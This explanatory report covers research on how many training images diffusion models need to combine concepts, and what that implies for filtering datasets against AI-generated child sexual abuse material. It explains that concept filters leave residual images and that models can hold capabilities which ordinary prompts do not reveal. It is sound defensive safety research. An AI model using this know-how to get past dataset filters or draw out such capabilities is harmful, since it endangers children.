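# How many training images a text-to-image model needs to combine concepts, and what that means for removing harmful ones

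## The question and the ideas it rests on

A text-to-image model turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned images, often billions of them gathered from the web. A trained model can draw things that no training image showed by combining properties that appeared only in separate images. Researchers call this ability composition, or concept fusion. Much of the models' usefulness comes from it, but it also makes harmful images harder to prevent. If a developer deletes every image of some harmful thing before training, the remaining images may still contain all the parts the model needs to assemble it.

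Some experiments, the first of them with simple synthetic shapes, suggest that a model rarely or never combines concepts when its training data contains fewer than a certain number of images of one of them (the critical number). If the same holds for large models, a filter that misses some images of a concept might still prevent the combination, provided that the number missed stays below the critical number. The question matters mainly because of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

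### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the models in this research are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The training program takes an image from the dataset, adds a known amount of random noise, and gives the result to a neural network along with the caption and the noise level. The network estimates the noise. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's weights, its numerical settings, to reduce the error.

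The network receives xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε, where x₀ is the clean image and ε is the noise. As the noise level t rises, aₜ falls towards zero, so less of the image remains. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖², where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise and c is the caption, or in smaller laboratory models a plain label such as "blonde hair". To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the prompt to estimate the noise and remove a little of it. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

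Commercial-scale systems have more parts. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) describes three in Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, an autoencoder that compresses images and expands them again, and the denoising network. Developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and use ready-made versions of the other two. Filtering the image collection therefore does not change what the text encoder learned earlier from its own data.

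The training objective on its own rewards copying, because a network that reached the lowest possible error on a finite dataset could generate only the images in that dataset. Real networks fall short of that optimum and so generalise, which here means producing images that fit the prompt but match no training image. Composition requires more than drawing a new face. A model that has seen thousands of blondes can draw another by staying close to those examples, but if none of them wore eyeglasses, drawing a blonde in eyeglasses means combining features that never appear together in the data.

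### Two overlapping sets

Creţu and colleagues define a concept as a yes-or-no property, such as "has glasses on the face", together with a function that marks each image True if it depicts something with that property and False otherwise. The set of all images that show a person with blonde hair overlaps with the set of all images that show a person in eyeglasses, and the overlap contains images of blondes who wear eyeglasses. Blonde hair and eyeglasses are the ingredient concepts, and the overlap is their combination.

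Suppose a developer trains a model on images from A and images from B, but none from their overlap, and a user then asks for a blonde person in eyeglasses. The model may combine the two concepts, or it may leave one out and return a blonde person without glasses or a dark-haired person with them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran this test on celebrity photographs and obtained blondes in eyeglasses from models trained without any such images.

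Whether an image belongs to a set depends on what it shows, not on what its caption mentions. A photograph captioned "woman laughing at a party" belongs to the overlap if the woman is blonde and wears glasses. A developer who searches only the captions can therefore conclude that the overlap is empty when it isn't. A researcher who makes the same mistake will think the model composed the concepts itself when it learned the combination from examples.

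### What to count

A statement such as "the model needs a thousand images" can refer to several counts. For example, a small dataset of 10,000 portraits might hold 3,000 blondes without glasses, 200 non-blondes with glasses, no blondes with glasses, and 6,800 people with neither feature.

The data contain 3,000 images of blonde hair and 200 of eyeglasses, but none of the two together. If a critical number exists, the scarcer ingredient would limit composition. The number of distinct combinations is a separate count. If all 200 people in eyeglasses have brown hair, the data contain only one pairing of eyeglasses with a hair colour. If the 200 also include people with black, red and grey hair, the data contain four pairings in the same number of photographs. Researchers call the share of possible pairings that appear in the data coverage.

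These counts tend to move together in practice. A developer who adds more photographs of people in glasses will usually add new hair colours too, so an improvement in composition could come from the larger number or from the greater variety. Only an experiment that changes one while holding the other fixed can separate their effects. Kale and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that composition requires a critical number of "training samples", without specifying which kind of sample they mean. In this report, the critical number always refers to images of an ingredient.

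### What a developer can filter

Concept filtering means removing every detected image of a chosen concept before training. A developer who wants to stop a model from combining certain concepts has three possible targets for filtering.

| The developer removes | Images that stay in the data | How the model could still produce the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Only blondes in eyeglasses | Blondes without glasses, people with other hair in glasses, everyone else | By composing two plentiful ingredients |
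| All blondes | People with other hair, with and without glasses | By composing eyeglasses with whatever blondes the filter missed |
| All blondes and all people in eyeglasses | People with neither feature | By composing ingredients that the filter missed on both sides |

The first target removes the fewest images but gives the least protection. It leaves exactly the training set used in the two-set experiment, with many images of A and many of B but none of the two together. Creţu and colleagues treat removing the combination as the minimum, because a well-trained model can reproduce what it was trained on, and removal stops it from copying those images. They conclude that a defence has to remove at least one ingredient as well. Removing every image of one ingredient also removes the combination, since each image in the overlap belongs to both sets.

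Filtering out an ingredient sacrifices more because nearly all the images it removes are harmless. In an extreme case cited by Creţu and colleagues, developers removed all people from the training data and then could not get the model to draw a person of any kind. This protection is effective, but few people would want such a model. The choice of ingredient also depends on how well anyone can define it. For abuse material, Creţu and colleagues filtered out children because they considered "person under 18" narrower and clearer than "sexually explicit conduct". They note that Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers excluded images that scored high for sexual content, could still generate such content. Filtering out both ingredients sacrifices the most, but it offers some insurance, because if combining them requires a critical number of images of each, pushing either one below its threshold is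 enough to prevent it.

The critical number matters because every filter misses some images, called residual images. If the number is high, a mediocre filter may suffice. If it is only a handful, a filter that catches 99.9% of a concept in a web-scale dataset could still fail. Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether removal at that level can keep a model from learning to produce CSAM. The most direct evidence so far is discouraging. The best detection method that Creţu and colleagues tested found 94% of the images of children, and models trained on filtered data could still draw a child wearing glasses.

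### Why the question is pressing

AI-generated CSAM combines two kinds of content that can be lawful separately: ordinary photographs of children and, in many countries, sexual material that shows only adults. Combining them harms real children. Kale and colleagues describe offenders who make likenesses of known victims or alter innocent pictures for blackmail, while investigators have to search a growing volume of material for children in actual danger.

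The firmest recent figure for the scale comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and has it taken down. Its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), also from the IWF, gives this as a 14% increase on the year before. The figure counts individual items that a person examined. The IWF also counts reports, each of which can contain many items, and *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) puts the number at 491 in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The charity has since warned, in a headline on the page of its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, that it found more AI-generated abuse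 images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Kale and colleagues cite a far larger number, more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. The items that IWF analysts confirmed rose by only 14%, which suggests that reporting habits changed at least as much as offending did. AI companies now scan their training data for existing abuse photographs and report what they find, and the American total may include some of those reports. The reporting system makes this hard to rule out. Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit, asked companies and hotlines in its progress review *Safety by Design* (2025) to flag whether reported material is AI-generated, AI-altered or unaltered. The 440,000 figure is therefore a poor measure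 of how much material people are generating.

The IWF's published totals do not show how much of this material a filter on the original training data would have prevented. Some offenders train existing models further on abuse imagery, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the totals do not separate pictures made that way from pictures that a model generated by combining concepts learned from lawful images.

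The best-known advice to developers is *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human wrote with several AI companies. It treats copying and composition as separate risks. Developers should detect, remove and report any abuse material in their training data to guard against copying, and keep depictions of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content to guard against composition. The second measure applies only to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and developers are expected to make "best efforts" to follow it. Developers of models built to make people look younger are advised to leave out adult sexual content altogether.

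Eleven companies have committed to the principles behind this advice (Thorn, 2024). Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed in April 2024, and Invoke joined that July. They agreed to address the risk of having both kinds of image in one dataset, and the rule about separating them is a recommended way to do so. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, adopted the rule itself in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. It is unclear how many of the others have done so. Creţu complained to Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, that many companies publicly endorse such recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well these work. Thorn wrote that more companies need a strategy against composition,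 in a review that relied partly on what the companies reported about themselves.

### Why researchers test stand-ins

The direct experiment would be easy to design. A researcher would train a series of models on data with ever fewer images of one concept, prompt each model to combine it with another, and count how often the combination appeared. But prompting a model for CSAM is a crime in the United States, even to test a safeguard. Kale and colleagues write that American law generally bars AI companies from accessing the material or training on it, while reporting hotlines may hold it but not generate it. Law enforcement may hold and generate it, but often lacks the budget or technical expertise to evaluate models.

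Researchers therefore use harmless proxies for the concepts they cannot test. Kale and colleagues used blonde hair and eyeglasses, and Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses. Thorn suggested checking separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic children. A model that does both well, and that combines concepts well in general, may be able to produce the illegal combination. This check requires no illegal images, but it assumes a link between producing the separate concepts and combining them, which is what the experiments are meant to measure.

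A proxy can show that composition happens and how it varies with the data, but it is much weaker evidence about the threshold for a different pair of concepts. Eyeglasses are small and change little else in a picture. A concept that alters the whole scene could need many more images, or fewer. Creţu told Koltermann that the field needs better proxies.

Britain has begun to open a legal route to direct testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) conceded that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce such material. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets a minister create a legal defence for testers whom the government has authorised. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates.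 The defence itself still needs regulations, and none appear to have been made by early October 2026. In the United States, access for vetted institutions is still only a recommendation to policymakers by Kale and colleagues. Even the British defence may not cover the experiment described above, because the Act applies to testing whether a technology can produce prohibited material, and it is uncertain whether that includes building a series of models to find a threshold.

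## Experiments with synthetic shapes

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) introduced the claim that composition needs a critical number of images. The researchers trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles to learn why large models combine some concepts and fail with others. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards in new colours, but when they asked for a panda in a new colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead. They suspected that the model had never seen pandas in other colours, but this is hard to check in a dataset of web images. Rendering the shapes themselves let them control exactly which combinations a model saw and how often. They compared the method to biologists' use of mice and fruit flies.

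### Eight classes on a cube

The dataset contained 5,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one object on a blank background. The object was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight classes. Images within a class varied, for instance in the object's position. The model received a short code with one digit for each property instead of a text prompt. Okawa and colleagues chose codes because a text encoder may fail to separate the concepts in a prompt, which would look like the image model failing to combine them.

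They arranged the classes in a concept graph. Each class is a point, and a line joins two points if the classes differ in exactly one property, so three properties with two values each form a cube. The concept distance between two classes is the number of properties in which they differ:

d(C, C′) = Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≠ c′ᵢ],

where cᵢ is the value of property i in class C, and the bracket counts 1 if the values differ and 0 if they match. A large red circle and a small blue circle are at distance 2, because both size and colour differ. For a class outside the training data, what matters is the distance to the nearest class inside it. The measure treats a change of colour and a change of shape as equally large, and Okawa and colleagues offer it only as a starting assumption.

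They trained their models on four of the eight classes. The paper's digit codes are inconsistent in places, but the results fit a training set of large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. Three of the remaining classes are then at distance 1: small red triangles, large blue triangles and small blue circles. Small blue triangles are the only class at distance 2.

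The researchers generated 50 images for each class and used three classifiers to identify the shape, colour and size in each image, with one classifier for each property. The classifiers had labelled every image correctly in a test on the original data. The researchers counted a generated image as correct only if all three properties matched the code.

### The order of learning

By about the fourth epoch, or complete pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. Most objects were red until about epoch 10, as were three of the four training classes. Around epoch 20, the model learned to draw blue objects for the classes at distance 1. It began drawing small blue triangles only around epoch 40, and its accuracy on them then rose abruptly, partly because an image counts as correct only if every property is right.

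Okawa and colleagues found the same order when they added a fourth property, a black or white background, which put some classes at distance 3. The order also held when they removed the network's global attention layers. A researcher who had stopped training at epoch 30 would have concluded that the model could not draw small blue triangles, although it could after ten more epochs on the same data.

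### Varying the number of images

To find out how much data the model needed, the researchers made one training class scarce and raised its number of images from 0 to 300. They did this twice, with a different class each time.

In one version, the scarce class was large blue circles. These were the only blue objects in the training data, so the number of circles was also the number of images showing blue. Once there were about ten, the model quickly learned to change an object's colour. In the other version, the scarce class was large red triangles, the only triangles in the data. The model learned to change an object's shape only after the number of images passed a higher threshold. The paper marks this threshold with a dotted line on a graph but does not give its value in the text.

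In both versions, the model needed more images to generate unseen combinations than to generate the classes in its training data. As the number of images grew, the model first reproduced the scarce class and only later applied its colour or shape to other objects.

Blue appeared only on large circles throughout, so adding blue images did not pair the color with new shapes or sizes. This separates the effect of the number of images from that of their variety better than most designs do. However, ten images are 0.2% of a dataset of about 5,000, and the results don't show whether the model needed ten blue images or needed one image in 500 to be blue. If it needed that share, the threshold in a dataset of a billion images would be two million.

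Okawa and colleagues also report that composing a rare concept takes considerably more training steps than reproducing images like those in the data, so a number of images that looks too small after a given amount of training might suffice after more. The results give no simple way to guess which concepts have low thresholds. Colour was the last property the model learned during training, yet it took only about ten images to learn in the experiments that varied the data.

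Training on many images does not guarantee that a model can combine concepts either. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training data were triangles, while large objects came in both shapes. When prompted for small circles, the model generated small triangles. The training data included many circles and many small objects, but no evidence that "small" and "triangle" were separate properties. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct the error, and further training on small circles made the model forget classes it had already learned.

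The researchers then tried mirror images of their arrangements, which swap, for example, large and small. Two of the four new arrangements led to the same kind of error. One of these mirrored the ordinary arrangement, in which the original model had composed every unseen class. So even with only eight classes, success depended on which four the model was trained on, and a threshold from one arrangement may not hold in another.

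### From a threshold to a filter

Okawa and colleagues argued that perfectly filtering a large dataset is probably impossible. They concluded from the frequency experiment that filtering can still be enough if it leaves fewer harmful images than the critical number. They suggested that developers decide how thoroughly to filter by studying how the chance that a model learns a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the training data.

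The experiment supports this for a filter that targets one of the concepts being combined, since the researchers made all blue objects scarce. It doesn't support removing only the combination, because the model learned to draw small blue circles even though the ordinary training set had none.

If the threshold for a harmful concept is about ten images, as it is for colour, a developer would have to remove all but a few images of it from the training data. A higher threshold, like the one for shape, would allow more to remain, but the developer would have to know in advance whether the concept behaves more like a colour or a shape.

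The scoring was also coarse for a question about safety. If a model fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. That hardly matters for studying when an ability improves sharply, but a model that produced an illegal image once in every 20 attempts would not be safe. An abrupt rise on a graph shows when a combination becomes common, and occasional successes may begin earlier.

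Okawa and colleagues warned that nobody should treat observations on this small system as definitive for large modern models, just as doctors cannot apply a finding in mice directly to patients. They meant their results as a source of hypotheses. Later researchers have identified specific gaps between the shape experiments and the real problem. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that this line of work mainly tests scenes with a single object, whereas large models have most trouble with several objects at once. The experiments also train the model on a large share of all possible combinations, half of them in this case.

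Okawa and colleagues ran one check on photographs, using 15,000 faces from CelebA, a labelled collection of celebrity pictures, shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels. The three properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. Accuracy again rose earlier for combinations at distance 1 than for the combination at distance 2, although one class at distance 1 improved before the training classes did. The researchers attributed this to the larger number of women in the data. Not every class reached full accuracy in the available training time, and the classifier for smiling was right only 86% of the time, which makes the scores less precise. The check tested the order of learning and did not vary the number of images, so it adds no evidence for a critical number.

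### Why some properties come first

Two later papers from an overlapping group of researchers examined how learning proceeds in the same kind of set-up. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) reduced the task to circles in two colours and two sizes. They generated 2,048 images for each class, at 32 by 32 pixels. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on the remaining class, small blue circles.

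The researchers varied how strongly each property showed in the image, for instance by making the red and the blue more alike. They call this strength the concept signal and define it as |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|, where z is the list of properties and G is the process that turns the list into an image. It measures how much the image changes when property i changes a little. The stronger the signal, the fewer training steps the model needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles.

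Before a model learned to combine concepts, it drew something close to a class it had seen in training. When asked for a small blue circle, it drew a small red one if size had the stronger signal, or a large blue one if colour did. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, and it resembles how a filtered model leaves out half of a prompt. The model's output then typically shifted suddenly towards the right combination.

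Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, worked out the mathematics for a simpler task without images. The training data are s clusters of points with equal numbers of points in each. Cluster k lies on its own axis at a distance μₖ from the origin, which stands for the concept signal, and the points scatter along that axis with variance σₖ², which stands for the variety of the data. The model has to return each point that it receives. The test is a point that combines the centres of all the clusters, and no cluster lies there. For a network with one layer and very small starting weights, the output along axis k after training time t is approximately

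μₖ(1 − e^(−aₖt)), with aₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/s.

The output approaches the correct value μₖ quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and a larger aₖ speeds this up. The model therefore learns a property earlier when its signal is strong or its data are varied. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, two clusters lie at distances 1 and 2, with a scatter of 0.05. The rates are about 0.5 and 2, so the model learns the stronger property about four times as fast.

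The number of images does not appear in the formula. Yang and colleagues assumed that each cluster has so many points that chance differences between samples cancel out, and a theory with that assumption cannot produce a critical number. The factor 1/s is each cluster's share of the data, so by the same arithmetic, a cluster with a smaller share would have a smaller aₖ. The model would learn that cluster's property later, but with unlimited training it would still learn it, so in this simple case there is no threshold below which the model never learns a rare concept. Real image models are far more complicated, and the assumption about sample size fails with only a handful of images. Still, the calculation is a reason to check how long the models were trained when a study reports a threshold.

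Yang and colleagues also found that in networks with more layers, the output may first move towards the unseen combination, then turn towards the training cluster with the strongest signal, and later come back. They call this swing-by dynamics. In a two-layer network, they traced the early progress to connections between different properties that happen to push the output in the right direction. Once the model learns the strongest property, these connections shrink and the progress disappears. It returns when the model learns the next property on its own. If the weaker property loses too much strength along the way, the model may never learn it.

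In diffusion models trained on big red, big blue and small red circles, the error on small blue circles similarly fell, rose for a while and fell again. A model tested only during the rise could appear to be getting worse at a combination that it was about to learn.

### Abilities that ordinary prompting misses

Park and colleagues also found that a model may be able to draw a combination long before it does so on request. They trained five models that differed only in their random starting points, and tested each one repeatedly during training. When given the ordinary code for a small blue circle, some models reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The researchers then used two stronger methods to steer the same models towards the combination. Both methods produced small blue circles in all five models from about 6,000 steps onwards, and neither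 worked much before then.

The two kinds of test measure propensity, which is how often a model produces the combination under ordinary sampling, and capability, which is how often it does so when the sampling is chosen to bring the combination out. Between about 6,000 and 8,000 steps, the models had the capability with little or no propensity. In the runs that never responded to the ordinary code, this difference lasted until the end of training. Park and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to compose and later learns to connect the prompt with that ability. To test this, they took the part that reads the code from a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions of the same model. In some runs, but not all, this brought out the combination at about the time when the stronger steering began to work.

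Incomplete labels made ordinary prompting less reliable. In a variant with red and blue circles and triangles, Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in the labels of some red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the model had never seen. As they hid the word in more labels, the generated triangle shifted from blue through purple to red. When the word was hidden in half the labels, three of five models still failed on the ordinary prompt after 2,000 steps, while stronger steering reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000. Web captions leave out many visible properties, so a large model could plausibly have abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal.

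Park and colleagues also trained a model on CelebA face pictures of men with hats, men without hats and women without hats. Over two million training steps, it never learned to produce women in hats from ordinary prompts, though with stronger steering it began to do so after about 500,000 steps. In a related test with smiling, the model did not fully learn to draw smiling women on request, even with 30,000 pictures for each class. Because 30,000 is far more than the few hundred images at most that mattered in the experiments with shapes, a failure under ordinary prompting does not necessarily mean that the data held too few examples.

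Park and colleagues varied the training time but kept the number of images fixed, so they did not measure a critical number. But their results affect how to interpret the critical number that Okawa and colleagues found using ordinary prompting. Suppose a model trained on five blue images never draws a small blue circle on request. It may have learned nothing useful about blue, or it may have learned to combine blue with other properties but not to do so in response to the code. Ordinary prompting cannot distinguish these two cases. The number of images at which ordinary prompting first succeeds is therefore an upper limit on the number at which the capability appears, for the same model and amount of training.

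A developer who removes training images until ordinary prompts fail may release a model that still has the capability, and a determined user might find a way to bring it out. This risk is greatest for open models. Park and colleagues saw a hint of the same gap between what a model can do and what ordinary prompts produce in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of their two kinds of steering improved some combinations, though they present this only as a proof of concept.

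The distance between the two thresholds is unknown, and the difference between 6,000 and 8,000 training steps does not correspond to a known difference in the number of images. Repeating the frequency experiment with the stronger steering at every number of images would measure the distance directly. Early in training, none of the methods that Park and colleagues tried could produce the combination. This is encouraging for such a test because it shows that a model can lack the capability, not just fail to show it. A filter would have to leave so few images that the model never gains the capability, however long it trains.

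## Why the ability to combine might appear suddenly

Okawa and colleagues attribute the abrupt rise in their shape experiments to multiplication, since a picture counts as correct only if its size, colour and shape are all right. If a model gets each property right in half of its pictures and its errors are independent, it gets all three right in only 0.5³ = 0.125 of them. At 0.9 per property the figure is 0.729, and at 0.99 it is 0.970. Most of the gain comes late, since raising the accuracy on each property from 0 to 0.5 adds 12.5 percentage points to the joint accuracy, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 60.

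To describe how this unfolds during training, they use a toy model. A task needs n separate abilities, and at each training step the model has a probability p of acquiring any ability that it still lacks. The chance that it has missed a given ability for t steps in a row is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has acquired that ability by step t is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The chance that it has acquired all n is

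(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

This assumes that the model acquires each ability independently and never forgets one. Solving for t gives the step at which the chance reaches a chosen target P*:

t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

With p = 0.01 and a target of 0.5, one ability needs 69 steps, two need 123 and three need 158. Each further ability adds fewer steps than the one before, and ten need about 270.

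The formula explains a delayed rise better than a sudden one. With one ability, the chance climbs from 10% to 90% between steps 11 and 230. With three, the same climb takes longer, from step 63 to step 335. But at step 10 the chance is only 0.09% for three abilities, compared with 9.6% for one. A graph for three abilities therefore stays flat for a while before it rises, which makes the rise look sudden.

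Okawa and colleagues measured shape, size and colour separately, and their results also suggest a simpler reason for the jump they saw. Colour stayed weak until late in training. Once shape and size are nearly perfect, multiplying by them changes almost nothing, so the joint result follows colour. Multiplication explains why good shapes and sizes did not help earlier, but not why the model learned colour when it did.

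The assumption that the properties are independent is also doubtful. If each of three properties is right in 90% of pictures, all three could be right in anywhere from 70% of pictures, if the errors fall on different pictures, to 90%, if they fall on the same ones. The model that drew small triangles when asked for small circles had linked two properties, and no calculation based on its ability with each property separately would have predicted that.

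### From training steps to training images

In the formula, t counts training steps. Reading it as a critical number of images requires the further assumption that each additional image of a concept works like an additional step, with an independent chance q of teaching the model that concept. After k images, the chance that the model has learned the concept would be 1 − (1 − q)^k.

That assumption weakens the case for a threshold, because a filter usually makes one ingredient scarce and leaves the others plentiful. The model almost certainly learns the plentiful ones, so their factors are close to 1 and the formula reduces to the one for a single ability. That formula has no flat start, and the first image adds the most. With q = 0.01, ten residual images would give a 9.6% chance of learning the concept, and a hundred would give 63%. The flat start returns only if the filter makes both ingredients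 scarce, in which case ten images of each would give a 0.9% chance. The multiplicative account therefore supports filtering out both ingredients, but it doesn't show that some number of residual images of one ingredient is safe.

The data fit the assumption only in part. In the shape experiments, the quick onset of colour is close to what the single-ability formula predicts, but the more distinct threshold for shape is not. The face experiments in the next section, where the change falls between 750 and 1,000 images, fit even less well. If the chance of success were 5% at 750 images, a single scarce ability would raise it to only 6.6% at 1,000 images. Reaching 50% would take about 240 scarce abilities, all needed at once. Perhaps a concept such as eyeglasses consists of many small parts that the model must learn separately, but if n can take any value, the formula can fit almost any curve.

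Showing a model ten images a hundred times each may not teach it as much as showing it a thousand images once. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, compared models trained on artificial data that they could generate without limit. Some models saw fresh examples at every step, while others made repeated passes through a fixed dataset until their error on unseen examples stopped improving. Both groups learned the rules of the data in the same order, but with a fixed dataset, how much they learned depended on its size. In that system at least, further passes could not make up for missing examples. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) also reports that the number of distinct combinations in the data matters more than the size of the dataset.

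### How many examples a hierarchy of parts requires

Favero and colleagues also derived how large the dataset has to be, which can't be derived from the toy model of training steps. Their data follow a made-up grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. One symbol at the top expands into s symbols, each of those expands into s more, and so on for L levels, so the finished string has d = s^L symbols. Pictures are loosely similar, since a scene contains objects, objects have parts, and parts have edges and textures. Each symbol can expand in m equally likely ways, called synonyms, and no two symbols share an expansion. The researchers draw the rules at random once and then keep them fixed.

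They trained diffusion models on datasets of different sizes, had each model generate 1,024 strings, and checked what share obeyed the rules at each level. With little data, the strings were correct over short stretches but made no sense as a whole. Correct structure at higher levels appeared only with more data. Learning the rules at level ℓ took a number of examples proportional to m^(ℓ+1), so with ten synonyms, each further level needs ten times as many examples. For the whole grammar the law is

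P* ~ m^(L+1) = m · d^(log m / log s).

The two forms are equal because d = s^L. Favero and colleagues define P* as the dataset size at which half of the generated strings obey the top-level rules, and report that the law does not depend on that choice.

The law follows from comparing a signal with noise. The model can learn that two expansions are synonyms because they occur in the same surroundings. The statistical link between a symbol and a group of symbols related to it through level ℓ is typically of size (v³m^(ℓ+2))^(−1/2), where v is the number of different symbols at each level. In a dataset of P examples, chance alone produces apparent links of about (v²mP)^(−1/2). The real link becomes detectable once the two sizes are equal, at P = vm^(ℓ+1).

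This growth is polynomial in d, meaning that d is raised to a fixed power. If the model had to learn every string separately, the number of examples would grow exponentially. With s = 2 and m = 4, the power is 2, so doubling the length of the strings from 8 to 16 symbols multiplies the required number of examples by four. The number of possible strings from one starting symbol rises much faster, from 4⁷ = 16,384 to 4¹⁵, or about a billion. The model avoids exponential growth because once it has grouped the synonyms at one level, it can treat each group as a single unit when it learns the next.

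Unlike the multiplicative formula, this theory gives a reason to expect a threshold in the number of examples. Below P*, noise hides the information the model needs, and longer training does not recover it. But the noise shrinks gradually, in inverse proportion to the square root of the dataset size, and the law predicts where the rise occurs, not how steep it is. The derivation also assumes that the network learns a level as soon as the link becomes detectable. The experiments are consistent with this assumption, and the amount of data a simple clustering program needed scaled in the same way, but Favero and colleagues proved it only for a much simpler network taking a single training step.

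The theory leaves out several things that matter for filtering. It treats all expansions as equally common, so no concept is rare, and P counts all training examples rather than images of one ingredient. The models receive no prompts. The training strings are a random sample from the whole grammar, so no pairing of concepts is systematically absent. A scaling law also omits the constants, so it cannot tell us whether a model needs ten images or a thousand. A web-trained model has already learned edges, textures and faces from other pictures, and may need far fewer images of a scarce concept than the law for a whole dataset suggests.

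Favero and colleagues checked the order of learning on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The model first produced textures, then patches of colour, then object-like parts, and finally coherent scenes. They followed a single model through training and did not vary the dataset size, so the result supports the hierarchy but does not test the scaling law.

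### When concepts learned apart can combine

Having enough examples of each ingredient does not ensure that a model can put them together. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, worked out a condition under which combining is certain to succeed. They studied a method that adds up noise estimates from separate models, or from one model given separate prompts:

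ε̂_combined = ε̂_b + (ε̂₁ − ε̂_b) + (ε̂₂ − ε̂_b).

Here ε̂_b is the estimate for a common background, and each bracket holds the change that one concept makes to it.

The condition, which they call Factorized Conditionals, is that each concept controls its own set of pixels, independently of the others, and leaves the rest of the picture as it would be in the background. For example, one set of pictures might show an object at the lower left of an empty scene, and another set might show an object at the upper right. The first bracket then changes only pixels at the lower left and the second only pixels at the upper right, so each object appears as if pasted into place. Bradley and colleagues proved that ordinary sampling produces the right combination in this case, even if no training picture contained two objects.

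Most concepts share pixels with other concepts. An oil-painting style, for example, affects the whole image. The theory covers such concepts if the image can be translated into features so that each concept controls separate features, even if the translation is unknown. The correct combination then exists mathematically, but a diffusion model is not guaranteed in general to be able to sample from it. In SDXL, a larger relative of the original Stable Diffusion, "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat" but not with "photo of a horse", because the dog and the horse would each be the main subject.

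A user who types a new prompt relies on a single model to combine the concepts. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studied this case using CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of pictures of simple three-dimensional objects. The models had to place objects at given locations, sometimes with more objects than any training picture contained. The table gives the largest number of objects that each model could place at least some of the time.

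| How the labels gave locations | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one object at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of all the objects | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one object, with locality built in | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Models in the same column were trained on the same pictures, yet the results range from 2 to 9 for models trained on one to three objects. The models that succeeded had learned to make each part of the picture depend only on nearby pixels and the label for that place. Bradley proved that this pattern, called a local conditional score, is equivalent to the kind of separation that makes concepts combine. To test whether the pattern caused the success, she built it into the network of a model that had failed, and the model then succeeded. The first column is the closest to learning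 concepts separately, and none of the ordinary models trained on single objects could place two.

A critical number measured with one form of labels may therefore not hold for another, even with identical images. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that models which represent images with discrete codes combine concepts less well, so the training objective also has an influence. It is unclear how far these findings explain commercial systems. Bradley found that in SDXL most words influenced all parts of a picture about equally. Inside the network, concepts of different kinds, such as animals and art styles, were more separate than concepts of the same kind, but she calls this evidence only suggestive.

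The theory adds a reason for caution about proxies. Eyeglasses and hair occupy mostly different pixels, which comes close to the favourable condition, while a concept that alters a whole scene does not. But the proofs only show when combining must work, so nobody can infer from them that a model will fail to combine a harmful pair.

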